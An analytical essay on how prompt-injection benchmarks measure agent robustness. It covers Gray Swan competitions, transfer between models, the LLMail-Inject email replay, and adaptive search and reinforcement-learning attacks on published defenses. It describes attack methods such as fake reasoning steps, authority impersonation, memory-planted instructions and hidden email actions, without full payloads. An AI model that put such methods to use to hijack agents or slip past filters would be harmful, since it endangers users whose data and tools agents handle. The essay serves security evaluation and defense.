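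Keeping attacks secret also doesn't stop them from becoming outdated. The organizers planned to update ART through further competitions, which would help, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones unless they reran the old models on the new attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic introduced a replacement benchmark built from a newer competition on indirect injection. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic explained that it had retired ART because its models had been "at or near maximum performance" for several releases, so their scores differed little from one release to the next.

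## The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

The benchmark that replaced ART in Anthropic's system cards grew out of another Gray Swan competition, which ran for three weeks with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition was run. The researchers kept some of the successful attacks and tried each one on every model, including the model it was developed against. Their figures can be used to estimate how much the attacks developed against a model add to that model's score.

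### The contest

Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as a mailbox or an online shop, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

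In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final answer. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation up to where their text was inserted, they knew which action they had to cause, and they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names that differed between participants. Most models ran without extended thinking, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off separate safety filters, so the results apply more to models than to finished products.

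Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios, excluding four pilots, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants do not seem to have been running out of attacks, even against the most robust models.

The seventeenfold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, for an attack success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The gap in harmful actions alone is therefore about eightfold. That comparison is more useful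 for some attacks, because an agent that has forwarded an invoice has already done the harm, even if its summary looks suspicious.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could see so much of the conversation. Attackers who see less would probably do worse. But the rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' first tries, so a skilled attacker with the same view could do much better.

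### From 8,648 successes to 2,679 attacks

To build the benchmark, the organizers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so each model could supply at most 369 attacks across the 41 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 315, but GPT-5.1 supplied only 109 and Opus 4.5 only 44. Seven models, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, account for 70% of the 2,679 attacks. ART's mix of source models was nearly even because its cap of five was reached almost everywhere.

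The cap still hides much of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate and attempt count imply about 1,670 successful attacks against it, and the benchmark contains roughly a fifth of them. Only about 60 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, and the benchmark contains most of those.

The organizers then ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 without thinking. For models that can't process images, they left out the computer-use attacks and ran the other 2,449. The table gives seven of the fifteen scores.

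| Target model | Attacks found on it | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | 0 | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

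Many attacks failed when the organizers reran them on the model they came from. The share that succeeded again was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, and about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Such failures are to be expected, since the organizers kept an attack after a single success. Dziemian and colleagues would have preferred to run each attack several times but found this impractical at the competition's scale.

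Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to hijack in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier both did worse than it in the replay. One likely reason is the mix of scenarios. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer-use scenarios and 8.9% in tool-use scenarios, but only 230 of the 2,679 benchmark attacks, about 9%, are for computer use. The cap probably mattered too, because it discarded most of the successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set still contains more attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on any other model, which should have made it look worse, so those attacks can't explain its better rank.

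The most successful strategies also changed. Attacks that inserted fake reasoning steps had the highest success rate in the competition, 4.3%. In the replay they succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less often than three other strategies at around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the expected format for reasoning differs between models, so fake steps that work on one model may work less well on another. Similarly, AgentDojo's default attack was less effective when it called GPT-4o "Claude".

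### The transfer matrix

Dziemian and colleagues arranged the replay results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell gives the share of attacks found on the source that worked on the target.

The 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, and those found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 12% to 69%. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on 25% to 64% of tries against more vulnerable models, but on 1% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0% against Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks developed on robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

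Much of this asymmetry comes from the targets. Opus 4.5 resisted nearly everything, so attacks found on a weak model were almost bound to fail on it. Comparing different sources on the same target is more informative. Against Sonnet 4.5, attacks found on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time, while attacks found on Qwen3 VL succeeded 1% of the time. The two Claude models may share weaknesses, but the contrast also appears with Gemini 3 Pro, where 16% of the whole set of attacks succeeded, compared with at least 44% of those found on Opus 4.5.

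Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but the scenarios could also explain part of the result. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, which were probably easy to attack on any model, while the attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro came from every scenario, including the hard ones. Comparing attacks found on different models within the same scenario would show how much of the effect remains.

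Copying is another possible cause, as it was for the attacks on o3 in the ART competition. Participants could find an attack on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the transfer rates, according to the paper.

The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. A transfer rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if all the attacks are independent, and some are probably rewordings of others, which would widen it. If only about half the attacks worked again on Opus 4.5, the model they came from, they were more effective on some other models.

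Uneven effort could also have affected the competition results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled people had a lot of influence. Dziemian and colleagues reply that between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and that models with more attackers didn't clearly have higher success rates. This suggests that differences in attention didn't distort the results much, but it doesn't show whether the models faced equally skilled or persistent attackers. Participants could switch models at any time, and the best ones may have moved on after repeated failures. Dziemian and colleagues also caution against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

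### Taking a model's own attacks out of its score

The replay scores include each model's own attacks, which Dziemian and colleagues left in for consistency. Including them makes a large difference to Opus 4.5's score.

Its score of 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successes in 2,679 tries. At least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on it again, so they supplied between 22 and 44 of those successes. Without them, the score is at most

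(67 − 22) / (2,679 − 44) = 45 / 2,635 = 1.7%,

and at least

(67 − 44) / (2,679 − 44) = 23 / 2,635 = 0.9%.

Without the attacks found on Opus 4.5, the model's score is therefore between 0.9% and 1.7%. Those attacks make up only 1.6% of the set but account for at least a third of the successes against the model.

Other cells of the matrix support this estimate. Attacks found on Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 at least 12% of the time, or about 18 successes out of 150. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 between 1% and 5% of the time, which adds about 5 to 23 successes out of 454. The total is therefore 23 to 41 before counting the remaining models, which fits the estimated range of 23 to 45.

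Attacks found on Sonnet 4.5 may put Opus 4.5 at a similar disadvantage because the two models are closely related. Excluding every attack found on a Claude model would lower Opus 4.5's score to at most about 1.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changes less in relative terms. Its 45% corresponds to about 1,206 successes. If at least half of its own 344 attacks worked again, they account for 172 to 344 of those successes, and its score excluding those 344 attacks is between 37% and 44%.

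Comparing these two source-excluded scores would favor Opus 4.5, because its test excludes the 44 attacks that transferred best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's test still includes them. A fair comparison would use only the benchmark's 2,291 attacks that were found on neither model.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole set | 2.5% | 45% |
| Without the target's own attacks | 0.9–1.7% | 37–44% |
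| Without attacks found on either model | at most 2.0% | 36–44% |

The large gap remains, so the choice of source models did not create it. Source exclusion matters more when scores are close. A model that scored 2% without having been in the competition would look better than Opus 4.5 on the published figures but do worse than Opus 4.5 on attacks found on other models.

Nobody had looked for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, so its 16% attack success rate, or about 429 successes, needs no correction for attacks found on the model itself. Even if all those successes came from the 2,335 attacks that weren't found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 18% of those attacks would have worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 37% to 44% on the older model. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at resisting these attacks. It is much less certain how well it would have resisted participants searching for its own weaknesses, and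 16% is probably too low an estimate of their success rate.

The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K2 has the opposite problem. The thinking version had an attack success rate of 30%, with 211 attacks developed against it in the set, while the non-thinking version had a rate of 35% with none. Removing the 211 attacks would probably widen the thinking version's lead, though one pair of models is weak evidence about thinking in general.

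### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan published the software for running the scenarios but kept nearly all the attacks private. Outsiders can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark. The public sample consists of 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model (one whose developer has not released its weights).

Withholding attacks that work on widely used products is sensible, but it leaves researchers with an unrepresentative sample. The 95 public attacks include only those that failed against the closed models in the replay, just as ImageNet-A includes only pictures that the networks used to filter it got wrong. A low success rate for these attacks against one of those models would therefore be almost no evidence that the model is robust. The rate might not be exactly zero, because the replay tried each attack only once per model, and a few could work on a second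 try. The sample is more useful for checking that the software runs properly or for studying why attacks fail to transfer.

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the complete attack data on that developer's models and on the open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full dataset. CAISI plans to use it to improve its security measurements and to advise on the design of future competitions.

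For Anthropic, this arrangement covers 337 benchmark attacks found on Claude models and 957 found on the four open-weight models, or 48% of the benchmark. OpenAI's share is 46%. The stated purpose is to support research on robustness, and training on real attacks is a reasonable way to make a model harder to hijack. But if a developer trained its next model on these attacks, nearly half the benchmark would be in that model's training data, and a low score would be hard to interpret.

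Anthropic also proposed the competition and, like OpenAI and Meta, has employees among the paper's authors. The random model names kept participants from deliberately sparing a sponsor's model. But the developers helped design the scenarios, where a developer could more easily influence the results, even unintentionally.

### Later scores

The scores in Anthropic's cards come from later versions of the benchmark, not from the 2,679 attacks. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, reports results on a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reports the injection results for Fable 5.1.

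| Set | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 28 scenarios | GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

All the models used extended thinking. On the larger set, the most robust model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9.

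Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between the two sets. Anyone who had read in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that the rate had dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 could take the later 4.8% for a relapse. The test had changed, though. If every scenario counts equally and the original 28 gave the same results as before, the average for the nine added scenarios must be

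(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 = 13.5%.

The new material was apparently far more effective against Opus 5 than the old. Opus 5's higher attack success rate may also have come from a change in the test setup. Gray Swan ran the second test with Anthropic's general safety filters on, and when a filter blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 sometimes answered it instead. Anthropic found no sign that this raised attack success for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so it is probably not the main reason.

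Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs, and luck could easily have halved or doubled that number. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap to Opus 5, whose rate of 0.4% would mean about 28 successes in the same number of runs.

Anthropic no longer reports scores for models that participants attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark, because attacks tailored to those models put them at a disadvantage. The Opus 5 card had included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a note that its results were not directly comparable. Leaving out the targeted models has an advantage over source exclusion, since every remaining model faces the same attacks. But newer versions of the targeted models are still included, and they may share the same weaknesses. The remaining models' scores are also all probably lower than they would be in a new competition, because nobody had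 searched for attacks on those models.

In describing the benchmark, Anthropic doesn't say in either card whether it trained on data from the competitions, but it does say that it kept the 129 browser environments out of training. The omission makes Fable 5.1's low score harder to interpret, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained on the attacks.

Fable 5.1 also loses its lead over Opus 5 in a different test. Gray Swan ran Shade, its automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts in each. With thinking on and no injection-specific safeguards, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5. On the fixed attacks, coding had been one of Fable 5.1's strongest areas, with an attack success rate of 0.3% within 15 attempts. Someone who used the overall benchmark scores to choose between the two models for a coding agent would have picked the one that Shade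 hijacked more than three times as often.

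## Old attacks that still worked: replaying the LLMail-Inject data

Fixed attacks missed Fable 5.1's weakness in coding, which an adaptive attacker then found. But old attacks can also expose a weakness that other fixed tests have missed. The best case for reusing attacks comes from LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft launched in December 2024. Its organizers later ran attacks from the contest, unchanged, on four other models. The attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning, although the attack success rate against that model is close to zero on the usual agent benchmarks.

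### The contest

Participants attacked a simulated email assistant that could read a user's mail and send messages. In each attempt, a participant wrote one email to the user, who then asked the assistant an ordinary question about the inbox. An attack fully succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defense failed to detect it, and the assistant sent a message to the right address with the right content.

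Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes 40 levels, each combining a way of retrieving emails, one of two models (Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini) and a defense. One defense marked the untrusted text so the model could tell it apart from instructions. Two others, a trained classifier and a second language model, checked the text for injections. A fourth, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal states before and after it read the emails, looking for signs of drift from the user's task. On the hardest levels, the organizers combined the defenses, so a single email had to get past all of them.

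Participants were adaptive attackers because they knew which defense they faced and could revise their emails after each failure. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists developing new attacks "against specific defenses" as a purpose of the contest. The participants' emails, however, are now a static test set.

839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) recounted the public data and found full success in 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second, or about 3,300 emails in total.

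### The replay

The table sets the replay rates from *LLMail-Inject* beside scores on four fixed benchmarks from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark scores are for the 70-billion-parameter version of the paper's model, also called Meta-SecAlign, which is a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. InjecAgent tests agents that call tools, and WASP tests agents that browse the web. SEP involves no tools and measures whether a model answers a stray instruction in a text it was asked to process.

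| Model | LLMail-Inject replay | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | WASP (complete attack) | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 20.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | – | – | – | – |
| Meta-SecAlign | 32% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning in the replay | 22.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 52.6% |

GPT-5 and Meta-SecAlign look nearly immune on the three agent benchmarks. GPT-5's 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDojo amounts to one or two cases. From results like these, Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models mitigate injections "very well" in agentic tasks, though not in plain instruction following. The replay casts doubt on their conclusion about agentic tasks, at least for an assistant that reads email.

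Unlike the other fixed benchmarks, SEP had already shown that GPT-5 often follows stray instructions. But answering an extra question does little harm by itself, and SEP couldn't show that GPT-5 would also use a tool to carry out such an instruction.

### Which models and which attacks

*LLMail-Inject* describes the replay as a test on models released after the competition, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before the competition began. GPT-4o is also closely related to GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that participants attacked. Its 58% is the highest rate in the replay, as one would expect if related models share weaknesses, and is poor evidence that attacks still work on a new generation of models.

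The other three models are better tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini came out in August 2025. Meta-SecAlign came out in July 2025. Its underlying Llama model dates from December 2024, but its training to resist injections came after the contest's first phase. The contest data was public by June 2025, so developers could have trained any of the three models on it before release. That would have lowered the replay rates, so it can't explain the high rates. Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign using only simple simulated injections and none of their test attacks.

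*LLMail-Inject* does not report how many attacks the organizers replayed or how they chose them. They probably chose mostly successful ones. Almost all the submitted emails had failed in the contest, so a random sample would be unlikely to reach 58% on any model, even with the defenses switched off.

The percentage depends heavily on which emails the organizers chose to replay. If they replayed all 3,300 or so full successes, a 22.8% success rate on GPT-5 means about 760 emails worked. If none of the failed submissions would have worked on GPT-5, those 760 would be 0.16% of everything participants sent, which is about as low as GPT-5's score on AgentDojo. The true share is probably higher, because some emails that a defense blocked in the contest might have hijacked an undefended GPT-5. Still, 22.8% is the success rate for selected attacks, not the chance that an ordinary contestant's email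 would work.

### Why older attacks found more

AgentDojo's default attack wraps each of the attacker's goals in the same text. A model that has learned to resist that text will do so in nearly every case, so hundreds of test cases can end up testing a single trick. The contest emails, by contrast, came from hundreds of people, and the successful ones had already got past a defense. This excludes attacks that a classifier could easily spot or that a model ignored once the text was marked as untrusted.

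Meta-SecAlign may defend unusually well against template attacks. To train the model, its developers took ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe, and inserted an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the accompanying data. In a tenth of the training examples, they also added a fake answer before the inserted instruction. The model learned to follow the user's instruction and ignore the inserted one. Many benchmark injections have the same structure, with an unrelated instruction that stands out from the surrounding text. An attacker who has spent weeks getting past filters has good reason to write something that stands out less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

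*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which shares its lead author with *LLMail-Inject*, offers a more general explanation. It argues that defenses built on separating instructions from data miss attacks that manipulate the context, for instance by misrepresenting who is sending information to whom, or by making a forbidden transfer seem normal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that this can't be fully fixed, because an attacker can always invent a context that makes a blocked action look legitimate, and stricter rules would also block actions that really are legitimate. If they are right, training a model to ignore instructions embedded in data would reduce the success rate of template attacks much more than the real risk. The replay results fit this account but don't test it, because *LLMail-Inject* doesn't break down which kinds of email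 still worked.

The best evidence that an attack's style matters comes from *LongPIBench* (2026), which compared attacks on the same model and task. GPT-4o summarized emails containing injections. Template attacks succeeded 0% to 3% of the time, while attacks that impersonated an authority succeeded 69% of the time. A benchmark built on the templates would have rated GPT-4o as close to safe at this task.

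*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a looser comparison. It tested two models on 40 of AgentDojo's original workspace cases and 40 newly generated variants. Attack success rose from 0% on the originals to 45% on the variants for GPT-4o mini, and from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Chen and colleagues built the larger Meta-SecAlign. But the variants can also differ from the originals in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success, so the change in wording may not explain the whole increase.

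### Other reasons for the gap

The replay rates are certainly high partly because the emails were selected for having succeeded in the contest. This selection was much stricter than the mild selection behind AgentDojo's default attack, since only about one contest submission in 140 succeeded fully. But selection alone can't explain the successes against GPT-5. Nobody selected the emails for working on that model, so the ones that succeeded must have transferred to it.

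The scenario may also have been easier. An email assistant has the tool the attacker needs, and the goal takes a single call to that tool. Some AgentDojo goals take several steps, and WASP counts an attack as complete only if the agent finishes the attacker's task. On WASP, GPT-4o began to follow the attacker's instructions in 17.9% of cases but finished in 2.4%. GPT-5 never began, so long or difficult goals don't explain its score of zero on that benchmark. In *LongPIBench*, the email task was equally easy for both kinds of attack.

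A third possibility, harder to dismiss, is that the replay used a looser definition of success than the contest. A full success in the contest required the right recipient and the right content. *LLMail-Inject* describes the replay as scored by whether the assistant made an unauthorized tool call. If any such call counted, an email sent to the wrong address or with the wrong text would have raised the rate in the replay but not in the contest. An assistant that sends unauthorized email has been hijacked, but an attacker who wanted a particular document may have gained nothing. Rescoring the same transcripts by the contest's full rule would show how much of the 22.8% remains.

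Different setups can also change a score substantially. GPT-4o's 20.4% on AgentDojo is less than half of the 47.7% in the original AgentDojo experiments. A gap of that size between the replay and AgentDojo would therefore mean little. But the gap for GPT-5 is about a hundredfold, and a scoring rule would have to be very lenient to explain that by itself.

### A minimum, but not a ranking

The replay firmly supports only the first of the three claims that people base on attack scores, which is that a weakness exists. Email attacks that were not written for GPT-5 or Meta-SecAlign could still hijack both models.

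The replay doesn't rank the four models by robustness, partly because GPT-4o is more closely related to a source model than the others are. Chance could also explain the gap between Meta-SecAlign's 32% and GPT-5's 22.8% if the replayed set was small or full of rewordings. Their order reverses on SEP, where the rate is 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% for GPT-5, so which of them is more robust seems to depend on the kind of attack.

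The replay rates also don't set an upper limit on vulnerability. An attacker working on GPT-5 today can try every email in the old set, drop the ones that fail and rewrite the rest. With the same setup and rule for success, the best attack available to them is therefore at least as good as the best one in the set, and better than the set's average of 22.8%.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) shows how much replaying old attacks can understate the real risk. It tests attacks that plant a harmful instruction in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect in a later session. The paper optimized attacks on GPT-5-mini, then ran them unchanged on GPT-5 with the same kinds of memory.

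| Type of memory | GPT-5-mini (attacks optimized on it) | GPT-5 (same attacks, unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from stored conversations | 80% | 70% |
| Earlier conversations kept in the prompt | 60% | 35% |
| Mem0, a separate memory system | 85% | 0% |
| Explicit memory | 15% | 5% |

The replay alone showed that GPT-5 had a serious problem with retrieval, but none of the replayed attacks succeeded with Mem0. The authors think the attacks failed there because Mem0 needs more precise formatting, and they expect that optimizing on GPT-5 would raise the success rates. They didn't try it because of the cost, so the failures might also be partly due to real robustness. A tester who ran only the replay on Mem0 couldn't tell whether the system was robust or the attacks were poorly suited to it.

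Replay is therefore a sensible first test, since a successful old attack refutes a claim of safety with little effort and lets the tester start fixing the problem. It shouldn't be the last test, because if the old attacks fail, the tester still has to do the laborious search for new ones. The replayed attacks should come from people who had to get past defenses, since replaying AgentDojo's templates would have found almost nothing wrong with GPT-5.

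### Models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replay of the contest emails on a model released in 2026. The 2% success rate against GPT-5.2 in *LLMail-Inject* came from newly written attacks, so we can't tell from it whether the original emails still work. The drop from 22.8% on GPT-5 may not reflect rapid progress, because the replayed emails behind that figure had probably already succeeded against some target, which was never required of the new attacks.

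Other researchers have mostly used the emails to build or test detectors. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), for example, removed duplicates, kept only English texts containing the word "system", and paired them with clean versions to test whether a detector could tell the two apart. Such tests don't measure whether an attack would hijack an agent, and over 99% of the raw submissions had failed to achieve the contest's goal.

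The contest's code and data are public, so it would be easy to replay the emails on newer open models. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, would be a good candidate. Chen and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 26.7% of the time without their defense and 2.2% with it. Running the contest emails on the model with and without this defense would show whether the defense also stops attacks that people wrote to get around defenses.

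## Fixed attacks against attackers that adapt

Meta-SecAlign resisted about 98% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 68% of the replayed contest emails, but a program that searched for injections aimed at Meta-SecAlign itself hijacked it in 96% of cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and tests 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them.

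### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how well they worked, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to decide what to try next. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient descent uses the model's internals to estimate which changes in wording would help, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
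- Search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts without any training. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search can tell a near miss from a complete failure.
- People attacked the agents in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

The researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best against each defense. They used a gradient attack on only one, RPO, a prompt its developers had optimized to block jailbreaks. The gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both train the model on examples of attacks.

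For prompt injection against agents, they ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The table compares the search with a single try of AgentDojo's default attack. The "fixed attack" and "search" columns show results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the defense, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense.

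| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Search | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
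| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% | – |

The 2% for Meta-SecAlign is its developers' own figure. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack themselves, it succeeded 5% of the time.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack's results ranked the defenses in roughly the right order. PIGuard and MELON blocked it completely, and they were also the two most resistant to the search. But these results greatly overstated how much protection they gave. Against MELON, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search 89%. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack's results couldn't be used to rank the defenses because every score was zero.

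The paper concludes that the prompt-based defenses did not make agents more robust. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This 28-point gap is too large to be explained by having only 80 cases. It could still be partly luck, because the researchers ran each search once and say that results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard also seems to help on both models, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

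### People and programs

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favors the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the automated search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do considerably better with several independent runs. The result is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

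The 100% is also a share of scenarios, not of attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching and low reasoning effort, only 0.3% of the contest submissions succeeded.

The contest's success rates don't reliably measure how much a defense helped. The organizers posted each task twice, once with the defense and once without, and didn't tell participants about the defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so it is very unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or participants reused on one version what they had learned on the other.

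### More tries or better attacks?

The search had up to 800 tries per case and the fixed attack had one, so the extra tries alone might explain some of the gap. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published an experiment that largely avoids this problem. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks and resisted them much better than the previous version had. New attacks written by the institute and its British counterpart raised the success rate against this model from 11% to 81%.

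Both figures are for a single attempt, so the difference doesn't come from extra tries in the final test. The new attack also didn't have to change for each task. Attacks developed for email and calendar work also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments, which suggests that the attacker needs to study the model but not the particular user's work. Making 25 tries instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

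In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) more directly separated persistence from learning. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers all earlier rounds, while the defender starts afresh each time, as a product would if the attacker kept opening new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each tested as both attacker and defender.

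| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues then gave some attackers the usual 15 tries but no memory of earlier ones. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. The sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In these scenarios, at least, repeated tries helped only when the attacker could learn from them.

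They also made a static version of their adaptive test. They took the full sequence of inputs from each of 62 contests that the attacker had won and replayed it three times against every defender. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of runs against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 11.8% of runs against the other two.

The gap between 67.2% and 11.8% shows that most of what the attackers learned was specific to one model. The 11.4% of all contests that live attackers won is a less suitable baseline for the 11.8%, because it includes every scenario, even the six that no attacker ever won, while the replay used only sequences that had already succeeded somewhere.

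The benchmark tests a narrower skill than AgentDojo does. Its defenders have no tools, so an attack succeeds if the defender's written answer breaks a rule, for example by revealing a password. The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so more rounds would probably have raised it further.

### Trained attackers against GPT-5.6

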